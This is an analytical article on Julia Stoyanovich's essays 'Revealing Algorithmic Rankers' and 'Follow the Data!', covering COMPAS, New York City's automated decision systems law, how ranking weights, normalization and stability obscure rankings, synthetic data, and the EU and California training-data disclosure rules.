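# Julia Stoyanovich's essays "Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" and "Follow the Data!"

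## The two essays and the dispute over publishing code

"Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" (2016) and "Follow the Data!" (2018) are short essays for general readers about algorithmic transparency, meaning what the operators of a computer system should disclose to the people it scores, sorts or helps make decisions about. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich wrote each with a different co-author. Both essays argue, for different reasons, that an algorithm does not become accountable just because the public can read its rules. Campaigners and lawmakers in those years often assumed that it did.

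Stoyanovich, then an assistant professor at Drexel University, published "Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" with Ellen Goodman on 5 August 2016. It appeared on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Goodman teaches information policy law at Rutgers Law School and later advised the US Commerce Department on algorithmic justice. Stoyanovich wrote "Follow the Data!" with Bill Howe, who directs the Urbanalytics Lab, a research group at the University of Washington. It appeared in The Ethical Machine, a series that the technology policy researcher Dipayan Ghosh curated for the Shorenstein Center at Harvard. ACM SIGAI's *Follow the Data* (2018), a blog post from a computing society's AI group, dates the essay to 27 November 2018. The think tank New America reprinted it on 14 December as *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with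 Data Transparency* (2018).

Stoyanovich has since moved to New York University, where she directs the Center for Responsible AI. She still holds the view expressed in the title of "Follow the Data!" According to NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026), she told statistical officials at the UN in February 2026 that responsible AI begins with the data that models use.

### Secret risk scores

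Stoyanovich and Goodman open with an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which they say amplified calls for open algorithms. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again.

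COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, none of them about race. Northpointe told the reporters roughly what went into the formula, including education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Angwin and colleagues could therefore establish the disparity by comparing scores with what people later did, but they could not say what caused it. Defendants were in a worse position. ProPublica reported the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year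 in county jail under a plea deal, but the judge looked at Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that without COMPAS.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that they did not base a sentence on the score alone and received a written warning about its shortcomings. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) reported the ruling and restated the privacy group's support for algorithmic transparency. On 1 August Angwin (2016) published an opinion piece in the New York Times, *Make Algorithms Accountable*. She complained of secret formulas, but what she asked for, in the version ProPublica published as *Making Algorithms Accountable*, was a right to examine and challenge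 the data behind algorithmic decisions, modeled on the 1970 law that lets Americans correct their credit reports.

"Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" appeared four days later and moves on from COMPAS after one sentence. Stoyanovich and Goodman chose as their main example a ranking of university departments whose method and data were already public. This is a sensible test, because if a ranking is hard to understand even when nothing is hidden, secrecy cannot be the whole problem. But a judge reading one defendant's risk score is in a different position from a student reading a department ranking, so what is true of the ranking may not be true of the score.

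### New York's source-code bill

ProPublica's investigation also helped lead to the law that prompted "Follow the Data!". James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, said the investigation had inspired his bill, according to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. His committee's staff also cited it, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017).

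Vacca introduced the bill, Int. 1696, on 24 August 2017. Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice* puts its length at 71 words. The bill covered algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would have had four months to publish the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. They would also have had to let the public submit its own data and see the results. This second requirement gets less attention than the first, though ordinary New Yorkers might have learned more from it.

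The room was full for the hearing on 16 October. Levinson-Waldman (2017), a supporter of the bill, described in *Testimony on Int. 1696, Relating to the Disclosure of Source Code* how hard it was to get information about predictive policing, the use of statistics to guess where crime will happen or who will commit it. The police department expected to spend about $45 million on the technology over five years. Her organisation, the Brennan Center for Justice, asked for records in 2016, received none, appealed without success and then sued. The police released some documents almost immediately but still refused to release the source code, arguing that criminals could use it to work out where officers would be. Levinson-Waldman thought this unlikely because such programs only direct officers to spend part of a shift in certain areas.

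The mayor's office objected that publishing the code would endanger New Yorkers' privacy and the city's cybersecurity. Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, adds a concern about the city's contracts with software vendors. Stoyanovich's essays object instead that code explains too little. Goodman, who had helped prepare expert testimony for the Council, took a position closer to Stoyanovich's. She told Government Technology that the city did not need to disclose the source code. She wanted independent audits for bias, and thought the city could explain what information a system uses without releasing the "whole blueprint".

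After the maker of Linksys routers agreed to release its source code following a lawsuit, Kagan downloaded a 277-megabyte bundle for one model and understood the router no better. Her more serious example is a DNA analysis program that New York's crime lab had used in thousands of cases. A federal judge unsealed the code and ProPublica published it, but people learned what it meant for those cases through a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science. Kagan takes this as evidence that open code is meaningless to the public without translators. That seems right, but the student could not have reviewed the code if the lab had kept it secret, so the case also supports publishing code for experts to examine.

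On 7 December 2017, the committee rewrote the bill, replacing the requirement to publish source code with a task force that would make recommendations. The Council passed it four days later. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law on 11 January 2018, according to the New York City Council's file on the bill.

New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) defines an "automated decision system" as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that are "used to make or assist in making decisions", including those that come from machine learning, other data processing or artificial intelligence. This definition is very broad, since it includes systems that don't learn from data and systems that only help a human decide. A city official had already said at the October hearing that anyone who uses a computer program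 is using an algorithm. The task force's remit was narrower, covering only systems that help agencies under the mayor's appointees decide on rules, policies or actions affecting the public.

Within 18 months of its creation, the task force had to recommend:

- criteria for choosing which systems its proposed procedures should cover;
- a procedure by which a person affected by a decision could request and receive an explanation of it;
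- a way for the city to determine whether a system disproportionately affects people by race, age, gender, disability or another listed characteristic;
- a procedure for dealing with cases in which such a system has harmed someone;
- a process for publishing enough information, technical details included "where appropriate", for the public to assess how each system works and how the city uses it;
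- whether the city could feasibly archive the systems together with their data.

The city did not have to follow the recommendations if doing so would break the law, interfere with policing, compromise public safety or reveal proprietary information. The last exemption covers the kind of information that Northpointe had kept secret.

Stoyanovich and Howe describe the law a little generously. They write that the task force would survey the agencies' current use of automated systems, but the law does not require such a survey. They also call it the first algorithmic transparency law passed by a US city, though it required no agency to disclose anything about an algorithm. Stoyanovich had a stake in the outcome, since de Blasio appointed her to the task force.

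### Rules, data and explanations

In the essays, a ranker is an algorithm that puts items or people in order, as the website csrankings.org does with computer science departments. Many rankers use a scoring function, a formula that gives each item a number to sort by. In the version of the csrankings list that Stoyanovich and Goodman used, the number came from publication counts, and Carnegie Mellon, with 18.3, ranked ahead of MIT, with 15.

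Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system derives its rules, such as the past crime records used to train a predictive-policing program. Input data are the records that a finished system scores, ranks or decides on, such as one defendant's answers to the COMPAS questions. The New York law's archiving clause also distinguishes the two, listing "input data" separately from the data used "to determine predictive relationships", meaning training data. A ranker with a hand-written formula has input data but needs no training data.

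"Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" (2016) uses "syntactic transparency" to mean disclosing an algorithm's rules of operation. The *US News* college ranking has it, because readers can look up the factors and their weights. The essay uses "interpretability" to mean that people can understand an outcome and not only the procedure that led to it. A department ranked 24th would have an interpretable ranking if it could find out why it is 24th and what would move it up. "Follow the Data!" (2018) also applies "interpretability" to data, where it means explaining a data set's statistical properties and how people produced it, and showing that it suits a specific use.

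In "Revealing Algorithmic Rankers", Stoyanovich and Goodman argue that syntactic transparency does not make an algorithm accountable, "even if the complete input data is publicly available". An outcome depends on how the formula and the data interact, and a person cannot see that interaction by reading either one. They list four sources of this opacity, including that an attribute's weight in a formula may be a poor guide to its effect on the ranking. Anybody who has the formula and the data can recompute the entire ranking on a laptop, but may still be unable to explain why one department ranked above another.

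"Follow the Data!" concerns a different failure, in which the public lacks information about the data. Stoyanovich and Howe point out that one learning algorithm, trained on two data sets, can make different predictions and different kinds of mistakes. Without access to the training data, they write, "it is impossible to know how an algorithm would actually behave". Taken literally, this goes too far, because if an agency released the complete trained model, outsiders could run it and observe its behavior without seeing the training data. But the New York bill referred to source code, and the source code of a learning system may contain only the generic procedure and none of the learned rules. Even with the trained model, outsiders could not find out how its training records were produced.

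Their policing example depends on that last point. Where crime records reflect a history of bias against poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods, a program that learns from them will send officers back to the same places. They argue that disclosing the algorithm is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding this kind of error, and that the public needs a record of how the data was collected. They extend the argument to systems that do not learn from data, such as the questionnaire that some agencies use to decide which homeless people get services first. Its score means little to someone who does not know the conditions under which people answered.

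"Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" (2016) claims that a formula and its data are not enough for an explanation. "Follow the Data!" (2018) claims that an explanation requires information about the data. These claims are compatible, but neither implies the other.

Both essays hold that transparency takes more than publishing code and data. In the 2016 essay, Stoyanovich and Goodman found the csrankings.org ranking hard to interpret even though the site had published both. The 2018 essay describes raw data sets as often unnecessary and usually insufficient for judging whether data suits a particular decision. Stoyanovich and Howe want agencies to release training data whenever possible, but they also ask them to describe the data's statistical properties, how people gathered and altered it, and its known biases. Readers often reduce the two essays to a request for data on top of code, a reading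 the 2018 essay's subtitle encourages. ACM SIGAI, for instance, welcomed that essay for stressing data "instead of the common focus these days on just algorithms". Stoyanovich's slides on the New York law, *Algorithmic and Data Transparency in NYC Agencies*, include both positions. They describe publishing source code as helpful but "sometimes unnecessary and often insufficient", and say that data transparency is "not synonymous with making all data public".

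## Why a published formula does not explain a ranking

Stoyanovich and Goodman list four sources of opacity: a score alone does not reveal a rank, a weight does not measure an attribute's effect, near-ties make some positions arbitrary, and a small change in weights can reorder the list. Princeton CITP published their full table of 51 departments. It includes publication counts and faculty numbers from csrankings.org, and two older figures from the National Research Council (publications per faculty member and average scores on the GRE, an admission test for graduate study). Anyone can therefore check the examples, some of which are better supported by the data than others.

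### Scores, ranks and near-ties

The University of Illinois's score of 10.5 means little until a reader knows that only four departments score higher. An extra point also moves a department up more places in some parts of the list than in others. With one more point, MIT would still be second, but New York University would rise from 24th to a tie for 18th, because scores are closer together lower in the list. The bottom eleven departments all score between 1.4 and 1.6.

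Stoyanovich and Goodman point out that when a ranking hides ties, the order of the tied items is arbitrary, and that a reader who sees only ranks cannot tell a near-tie from a wide gap. They say neighbouring scores from 16th to 48th place differ by at most 0.3. The table shows a gap of 0.4 between Northeastern and Purdue, but most gaps are 0.1, so the error does not affect their argument.

Near-ties are a weaker case than hidden ties. A department that scores 1.6 has a better publication record, by this measure, than one that scores 1.5. The order between them is arbitrary only if the site's counting errors are about that large, or if nobody who uses the ranking should care about so small a difference. Stoyanovich and Goodman do not estimate those errors.

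They also acknowledge that public data eases both problems. A reader with the whole table can see where a score of 10.5 stands and which departments nearly tie. These two sources of opacity are therefore reasons not to publish a formula without the data, or ranks without the scores, but they give little support to the stronger claim that a ranking stays opaque when everything is public. That claim has to rest on what happens with the weights.

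### What a weight of 0.5 is worth

Stoyanovich and Goodman imagine a formula that scores departments on faculty size (weight 0.2), publication count (0.3) and GRE (0.5), all "normalized" to a comparable scale. Faculty size has the smallest weight, but they write that it will be "the deciding factor" between top departments and the rest, because it varies most and because it rises with publication count, so the formula in effect counts size twice. GRE has the largest weight but hardly affects the ranking, because the departments' averages are so close together.

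The formula does double count, since faculty size and publication count have a correlation of 0.86 in the published table, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rest of the claim depends on how the values are normalized, which the essay does not specify. One common method divides every value by the highest in its column. The lowest GRE average, 758, then becomes 0.95 and the highest, 800, becomes 1, so the GRE barely separates the departments even with half the total weight. Another common method sets the lowest value in each column to 0 and the highest to 1, which spreads those 42 GRE points across the whole scale.

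The three middle columns, calculated from the published table, show the largest difference each attribute can make to a department's score.

| Treatment of the attributes | Faculty | Publication count | GRE | MIT's score | Yale's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the highest value | 0.177 | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.833 | 0.554 |
| Rescale from 0 to 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
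| None | 21.6 | 5.1 | 21.0 | 403.3 | 404.05 |

MIT is second in the original ranking and Yale shares 45th place. Dividing by the highest value keeps MIT second and puts Yale 43rd. Rescaling from 0 to 1 puts Yale 20th and MIT 25th, and drops Illinois from fifth to 31st. The last row uses the raw numbers because *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, a set of conference slides by Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman from November 2016, showed the same formula without normalization. Yale narrowly wins in that row.

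None of the three treatments produces the result that Stoyanovich and Goodman describe. GRE has little influence only under the first, where publication count affects scores more than faculty size does. Faculty size has the most influence only with the raw numbers, where GRE has almost as much.

This supports their thesis in a way they did not intend. A reader who had the weights and all the data still could not tell whether MIT ranks above Yale, because that depends on a processing step that nobody disclosed. But it also weakens the example, which was supposed to show that a fully disclosed formula can mislead. Once the ranker discloses the step, a reader can find each attribute's influence with a spreadsheet. If the step is rescaling from 0 to 1, each weight is the largest effect its attribute can have, and the main thing a reader still has to discover is the correlation.

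In the slides, Stoyanovich and colleagues also try to explain the real csrankings.org list by fitting a formula that predicts its scores from other facts about each department. Number of faculty gets a weight of 1.02, program size 0.05 and GRE 0.004, and they conclude that the site ranks largely by number of faculty. They may well be right, given the correlation of 0.86. But the slides do not give each attribute's scale, so the fitted weights are no easier to compare than those in the imaginary formula.

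### Dividing a rank among its causes

Stoyanovich's group later built *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), a tool that measures an attribute's influence directly. It adapts Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method adds players to the team one at a time, records how much each one changes the winnings, and averages each player's changes over every possible joining order. In ShaRP, the players are attributes and the winnings are a department's rank.

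To leave an attribute out, the program replaces the department's own value with values from other departments and works out the rank again. Write v(S) for the department's average rank when it keeps its own values only for the attributes in a set S. With n attributes, the contribution of attribute i is then

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. The contributions add up to the difference between the department's rank and the average rank.

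Pliatsika and colleagues motivate the method with an example of eight college applicants, ranked by a score that weights grades at 0.4, the SAT (a college admission test) at 0.4 and an essay at 0.2. Ranking the applicants by essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, although the essay has the lowest weight. This happens because grades and SAT add up to exactly 9 for six of the eight applicants, so only the essay separates those six.

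This example is better than the department formula because its full formula and complete data do mislead a casual reader. But it is also flawed, because Eli takes fourth place only by a tie-break, over one applicant under the full formula and over three when applicants are ranked by essay alone. Ranking by SAT alone, with the same tie-breaking, would also select the same four people, in a different order.

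A department's score and its rank can need different explanations. Texas A&M came 34th of 189 departments in a later csrankings data set that counts publications in four areas. Interdisciplinary work contributed most to its score, followed by AI and then systems research. For its rank, the order of these three was reversed. A few very high scores pull up the average score, so over 70 percent of departments fall below it, while the average rank is always the middle of the list.

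Pliatsika and colleagues advise the department to prioritize systems if it wants to climb. That advice draws a strong conclusion from small differences, since the three areas account for 20.8, 19.5 and 18.7 places of the department's lead over the middle of the list. A Shapley value also describes how a department reached its current rank, while the effect of one more systems paper depends on how far ahead the next department is.

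The researchers then tested whether such explanations help people. They recruited 13 doctoral students, postdocs, professors and research staff at their own institution. Seven received explanations of ranks, and the other six received explanations of scores. Each person answered 22 questions about one department's position, why one department outranked another, or patterns across the list. The rank group answered 73 percent correctly, with average confidence of 4.15 out of 5. The score group answered 67 percent correctly, with average confidence of 3.90.

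The two groups differed more on individual tasks than they did overall. Pliatsika and colleagues report that the rank group did much better at comparing two departments (57 percent against 36) but worse at spotting patterns (43 percent against 54). On one comparison, all seven members of the rank group chose the wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4. With so few people, the overall difference of six points could easily be chance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

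Everyone in the study received some kind of explanation, so it cannot show whether people understand a ranking better with an explanation than with the formula and the data. Stoyanovich and Goodman's argument would need evidence of that. People in the score group distrusted the ranking more. The most telling result may be that one of them kept wondering, reasonably, why a department ranked above another when the difference was almost imperceptible.

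ShaRP measures the influence of a department's own values. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) instead examines how much the choice of each weight matters and whether a computer can calculate that exactly. In its example of four items, doubling one of two equal weights moves the last item to first place.

For weighted sums, they prove that it is practical to calculate a weight's effect on an item's position exactly when the data and weights are small whole numbers. When the numbers have many digits, the problem is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient method. Calculating a weight's effect on whether an item makes a cutoff such as the top ten is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

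These results matter less for simple rankings. Standke and colleagues also show that exact calculation is always practical when the number of attributes is fixed, and that random sampling can estimate a weight's influence to within a chosen margin even in the hard cases. The 2016 formula has only three weights, so its operator could not justify leaving it unexplained by citing computational difficulty.

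### When the weights change slightly

The last source of opacity Stoyanovich and Goodman describe is instability, meaning that a slight change in the weights may produce a very different ranking. For example, they expect a formula that combines publications per faculty member with GRE scores to be unstable, because many departments have similar values on both and the two attributes would put them in different orders.

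This example also depends on how the values are normalized. Dividing by the highest value gives exactly the same order for every publications weight from 0.16 up to just under 1. With values rescaled from 0 to 1, raising the publications weight from 0.50 to 0.55 makes 17 of the 1,275 pairs of departments change places. Berkeley, for instance, overtakes Yale. But no department moves more than three places, which falls well short of the "significant re-shuffling" the essay predicts. The table rounds publications per faculty member to whole numbers, so the unrounded figures might give different results.

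"Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" leaves open the technical problem of measuring how stable a ranking is when its weights change, and omits this stability from the summary label it proposes for rankings. Two years later, *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018), which Stoyanovich co-wrote, defined a ranking's stability as the share of all possible weightings that produce exactly that ranking. With two attributes, each weighting can be drawn as a direction within a quarter circle. Any two items swap places at one direction at most, so the swaps divide the quarter circle into slices, each with a single ranking. A ranking's stability is its slice's share of the quarter circle.

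They applied this to CSMetrics, a website that ranks computer science institutions by a weighted mix of measured and predicted citations. Varying the weights on the two produces 336 different orders of the top 100. The published order holds for 0.32 percent of weightings, about the average, which makes it the 108th most stable. Cornell ranks 11th in the published order but 10th in the most stable one.

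FIFA seeded the 2018 World Cup using its ranking of national football teams, which orders them by a weighted sum of four years' results. Even among the rankings produced by weights very close to FIFA's own, the official ranking was not one of the 100 most stable.

These findings show that a published order can depend on a fairly narrow choice of weights, which neither the formula nor the data makes obvious. The measure is also strict. Even the most stable CSMetrics order holds for only 2 percent of weightings, so every available order is fragile by this standard. Longer lists are even less stable. When Asudeh and colleagues ranked diamonds on two attributes, stability fell from around one in a hundred with 100 diamonds to less than one in a million with 100,000.

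Jagadish later helped to revise the measure. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) object that it treats a swap at the bottom of a list as seriously as a new winner. Their version gives partial credit to similar rankings and lets the user decide which changes matter. They ranked 500 universities from the QS ranking using equal weights, then tried about a million small variations of those weights. Only 7 percent of the variations kept exactly the same top 100, but on average 98 of the original 100 universities remained in it.

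The claim that small changes of weight can produce "vastly different rankings" is too strong for a case like this one, because the top 100 changes little as a group. But whether a university near 100th place is included may depend on a choice of weights that somebody else could reasonably have made differently.

Stability does not make a ranking right, either. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that a stable ranking is likely to be more meaningful, but Chen and Jagadish say explicitly that stability does not determine which ranking is best, which seems correct. Mexico ranks below Tunisia in the official FIFA ranking and above it in the most stable one, but this is not evidence that Mexico had the better team.

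### Four harms, and what they assume

Stoyanovich and Goodman say that opacity leads to four kinds of harm. One, which they call meta-methodological, is that people cannot judge whether a ranking is the right tool. When there are many near-ties or the order is too unstable, they suggest showing groups of similar items instead. This suggestion follows from the demonstration if we add the modest premise that a ranking should not show differences the data cannot support.

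The essays also question the use of any process that nobody can explain, but a table of departments is not enough to support that objection. According to the November slides, an unexplained process is probably acceptable for recommending movies and probably not for college admissions. These cases differ in how much is at stake for people, which the table cannot show.

Another harm is that rankings hide the values of the people who make them. The demonstration supports this well. A ranker who announces a weight of 0.5 for GRE appears to value test scores most, but if that ranker divides by the highest value, test scores have almost no effect on the ranking. Published weights can therefore give a false picture of a ranker's priorities. The claim that the public is entitled to an accurate picture, or to a say in what the priorities should be, needs a further premise. Stoyanovich and Goodman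 also want to know whether the vendor checked the results against its chosen values, which can't be determined from the formula.

"Revealing Algorithmic Rankers" lists a harm under due process and fairness: people cannot be confident that their rank is correct, or that the ranker treated them like others in a similar position. Near-ties and unstable weights do give people reason to doubt what a rank means. But they don't imply unequal treatment, because a fixed formula gives identical records identical scores. Calling it unfair that two nearly equal candidates end up on opposite sides of a cutoff, or that a rejected candidate receives no explanation, requires a view about what rankers owe the people they rank. Most readers will accept such a view more readily for job applicants than for computer science departments.

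The remaining harm concerns political legitimacy. Stoyanovich and Goodman argue that when a ranking allocates public resources or donated organs, the public must be able to interpret the results, or it risks rule by algorithms that nobody can contest. This argument rests on a democratic principle and can't be tested with the department ranking, which allocates neither. They add that people should at least know how much better a ranking is than a random order. Measuring this requires an independent standard of which items are better, and neither the formula nor the data contains one.

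## What public agencies should disclose about their data

In "Follow the Data!" (2018), Stoyanovich and Howe argue that public agencies should explain where their numbers came from, because police records and surveys of homeless people are much harder for outsiders to check than the publication counts in the department ranking, which anyone can verify by looking up the papers. They use three cases: predictive policing, a questionnaire for homeless people and the assignment of children to schools.

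### Three systems and their records

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year. Police record 60 in the first district and 20 in the second because they patrol the first district three times as much. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences will send 75 percent of patrols to the first district. Someone who inspected the code would find no fault in it. If officers keep recording offences in proportion to their patrols, next year's records will again show 60 and 20, and the program's predictions will seem accurate.

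Publishing the crime records would not expose the problem either, since they contain only the two figures, 60 and 20. Publishing the patrol hours behind each figure would expose it, because readers could then see that police recorded the same number of offences per hour in both districts. This is why Stoyanovich and Howe stress the conditions under which data is collected. They go a little far in calling disclosure of the algorithm unnecessary, since the patrol hours only matter to someone who knows that the program relies on these records, but the police could explain that in one sentence. They also say that research has shown the effect "extensively", though they cite only Cathy O'Neil's popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

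The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire for homeless people, turns answers into a risk score without machine learning. If it asked about drug use, a woman answering in a private room might admit to it, while another answering within earshot of a shelter queue might not. The second woman would then get a lower score and wait longer, even though the formula treated both women's answers the same way. Stoyanovich and Howe offer no evidence of how much survey conditions change real scores, so their example gives a reason to ask about those conditions but does not show that the scores are wrong.

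The argument applies less well to school assignment. Stoyanovich and Howe write that the Department of Education's method for matching children to public schools is not transparent unless the public can see the data sets used to design and validate it. Those data sets would help outsiders check whether the method works as officials say. But a parent who wants to know why a child didn't get into a school needs different facts, such as who else applied that year, which children had priority and how many places there were.

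### What outsiders can learn without the training data

Outsiders can test a finished model without seeing its training data, so the claim in "Follow the Data!" that nobody can know without that data how an algorithm would behave holds only for a learning procedure. Howe, Stoyanovich and colleagues had recommended such tests a year earlier in *Synthetic Data for Social Good* (2017), which describes changing a system's inputs and studying the effect on its outputs as one of only a handful of ways to examine a vendor's closed product. In their example, a group of job applicants have similar experience, skills and current positions. If a model accepts the white applicants and rejects the one Black applicant, that is evidence of illegal discrimination, whatever data the model learned from. They argue that testers should construct such groups deliberately, because randomly chosen inputs may not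 include them.

This kind of test would not catch the policing error. A tester who enters 60 and 20 gets 75 percent, as the designers intended, and cannot tell that police missed 80 offences in the second district. People need information about the data to explain that error or to decide whether the records are fit for assigning patrols. The same information helps testers choose what to test, such as groups with few examples in the training data.

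A person who receives a score also needs data. Stoyanovich and Howe imagine a woman who enters her details into a system and gets a 42. As with the University of Illinois's 10.5, she cannot tell from the number why she got it, how she compares with others or what would improve it. To give her this information, the agency may have to release data about other people, who have a right to privacy that computer science departments do not.

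### Three demands and a substitute for private records

Stoyanovich and Howe want agencies to release data whenever possible and to publish statistical summaries that protect individuals' privacy. They also want agencies to explain how they collected and processed their data, including their assumptions, their criteria for including records, the quality of the data, and any known biases. They suggest releasing synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones, when the real records are too sensitive to release.

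Ping, Stoyanovich and Howe (2017) had already built a program, described in *DataSynthesizer*, that reads a private table and generates a synthetic one. It calculates how common each value is in each column, such as the share of people in each age band, and what share of the values is missing. It then adds random noise to these figures and draws new records from the result.

The noise is there to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that removing any one person from the data would hardly change the odds of any output. Formally, if D and D′ are tables that differ by at most one record, A is the program and O is any possible output, then

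Pr(A(D) = O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) = O).

A smaller ε gives stricter privacy. At the program's default of 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 10.5 percent. The protection weakens if people can request many versions of the data.

In its "independent" mode, the program draws each column separately, which keeps the overall distribution of ages about right but removes any link between age and income. Howe and colleagues show this with a standard data set about adults' incomes, where marital status and family relationship are moderately correlated in the original and uncorrelated in the artificial version. The "correlated" mode preserves some links by starting from a random column, then repeatedly adding the remaining column with the strongest statistical link to a set of up to four earlier ones. For example, it might draw an age first, and then an education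 level from those typical of that age. The "random" mode, meant for extremely sensitive data, fills the table with arbitrary values of the right type.

The noise added to protect privacy distorts small groups the most. In independent mode, Ping and colleagues add noise with a scale of 1/(nε) to each share, where n is the number of records. In numbers of people, the scale is 1/ε, which is 10 at the default ε of 0.1, regardless of the table's size. A group of 5,000 barely changes, but a group of eight has a 22 percent chance of vanishing, because the program resets negative values to zero. Correlated mode uses a scale of 4(d − k)/(nε), where d is the number of columns and k is the maximum number of earlier columns used to draw a new one. For ten columns, with ε at 0.1 and k at its default of 4, the scale is 240 people, so the noise would hide a pattern found only among a few dozen families.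 An agency can reduce the noise by choosing a larger ε, but this weakens everyone's privacy.

Synthetic tables made separately also may not link up as the real ones would. Howe and colleagues mention a Seattle study of whether children who had been homeless graduated from high school on time. The researchers had to link school records with homelessness records, and the usual agreements for sharing either kind forbid that. If each agency made its own synthetic table, matching the two would not show how homeless children fared at school. Howe and colleagues sketch a way to estimate the overlap without sharing records.

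Ping and coauthors built DataSynthesizer to help researchers, not to support public scrutiny. Their colleagues reported that data-sharing agreements typically took 18 months, and synthetic data would let outside data scientists start work in the meantime. Those scientists could correct their mistakes once they saw the real data, which the public would not see. Synthetic data therefore seems useful for showing the public what kind of records an agency holds, but it seems a poor basis for deciding whether a system treats a small group fairly.

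### How bias enters homelessness data

The most detailed example in "Follow the Data!" traces data about homeless people from collection to analysis. Agencies want to use this data to recommend services to individuals and judge which services work. Communities collect it in databases called Homeless Management Information Systems, where many values are missing and column names often mean little to outsiders.

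Some people are missing from the data. Howe and colleagues quote a New York Times report on a city that counted 75,323 homeless people, only 1,706 of them aged 18 to 24. Service providers said the real number of young homeless people was significantly higher, because the census mostly captured those who received social services. Whether such a count is fit for use depends on the decision. It might be good enough for planning the services that young people already use, but useless for estimating how many others need a bed.

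Howe and colleagues suggested filling this gap with synthetic records, either to help data scientists try out their methods or, where the collection was sensitive, to "obscure the fact that the gap exists." The second purpose is hard to reconcile with "Follow the Data!", which a year later asked agencies to publish the known biases in their data.

Analysts then clean the data and combine it with other sources. Suppose a table contains 50 families from each of two groups, and 30 families in the first group and 10 in the second lack an income figure. An analyst who drops the incomplete records keeps 20 families from the first group and 40 from the second. The first group's share falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, and the cleaned table doesn't show that 40 families were removed. Filling the gaps with an average income would keep the share at 50 percent, but 30 of the first group's 50 incomes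 would be made up.

A note of how many families the analyst dropped from each group would alert readers to the problem, but a synthetic version of the original table could hide it. DataSynthesizer's independent mode would keep the overall missing rate near 40 percent but spread the missing values evenly across the two groups. If an outsider then dropped the incomplete records, the remaining families would still be split about evenly between the groups. Correlated mode may have the same flaw, because Ping and colleagues describe a single missing rate for each column.

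Joining tables can also remove people from the data. For example, if an analyst keeps only families who also appear in a benefits database, families who never applied for benefits are dropped. Stoyanovich and Howe want a record of such changes to accompany the data for whoever uses it next. Software can produce part of that record, such as which areas the data covers, but people have to add the rest, such as that a system outage or a confidentiality rule explains why some entries are missing.

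Filtering also involves choices. Stoyanovich and Howe imagine an analyst who wants data for Queens, Brooklyn and Manhattan with a mix of ages and genders that matches the census. Matching the census could introduce its own bias, because homeless people may not have the same mix as the city as a whole. Stoyanovich and Howe mention the census only as one possible standard, but readers should be able to find out which standard the analyst used.

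In the last stage, a model learns from the data or an existing model makes predictions. Stoyanovich and Howe suggest measuring the model's errors separately for different groups, and going back to the earlier stages if one group fares badly. This is good advice, but if the test families come from the cleaned table, the error rates leave out the 40 families the analyst dropped.

The demand that agencies disclose "known" biases has a weakness, because a police department that has never compared its crime records with its patrol hours has no known bias to publish. Stoyanovich and Howe do not say who should check an agency's account of its own data, or what should happen to an agency that chooses not to look for biases.

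### What the EU and California require of AI companies

Two recent laws require companies that build AI models, rather than public agencies, to describe their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary for each model released since 2 August 2025, and have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form and sets 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

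California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the data. According to the law firm ECJ, the summary replaced a more burdensome requirement to describe each data set.

| What the 2018 essay asks for | EU template | California law |
|---|---|---|
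| The data itself, where possible | Names of large public data sets, with links | Sources or owners |
| Statistical properties | Size in broad ranges, languages, some other traits if readily available | Number and types of data points |
| How people collected it | Web crawlers, dates, kinds of website, most heavily used domain names | Dates, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| How people altered it | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why |
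| Known biases | No field | No item |
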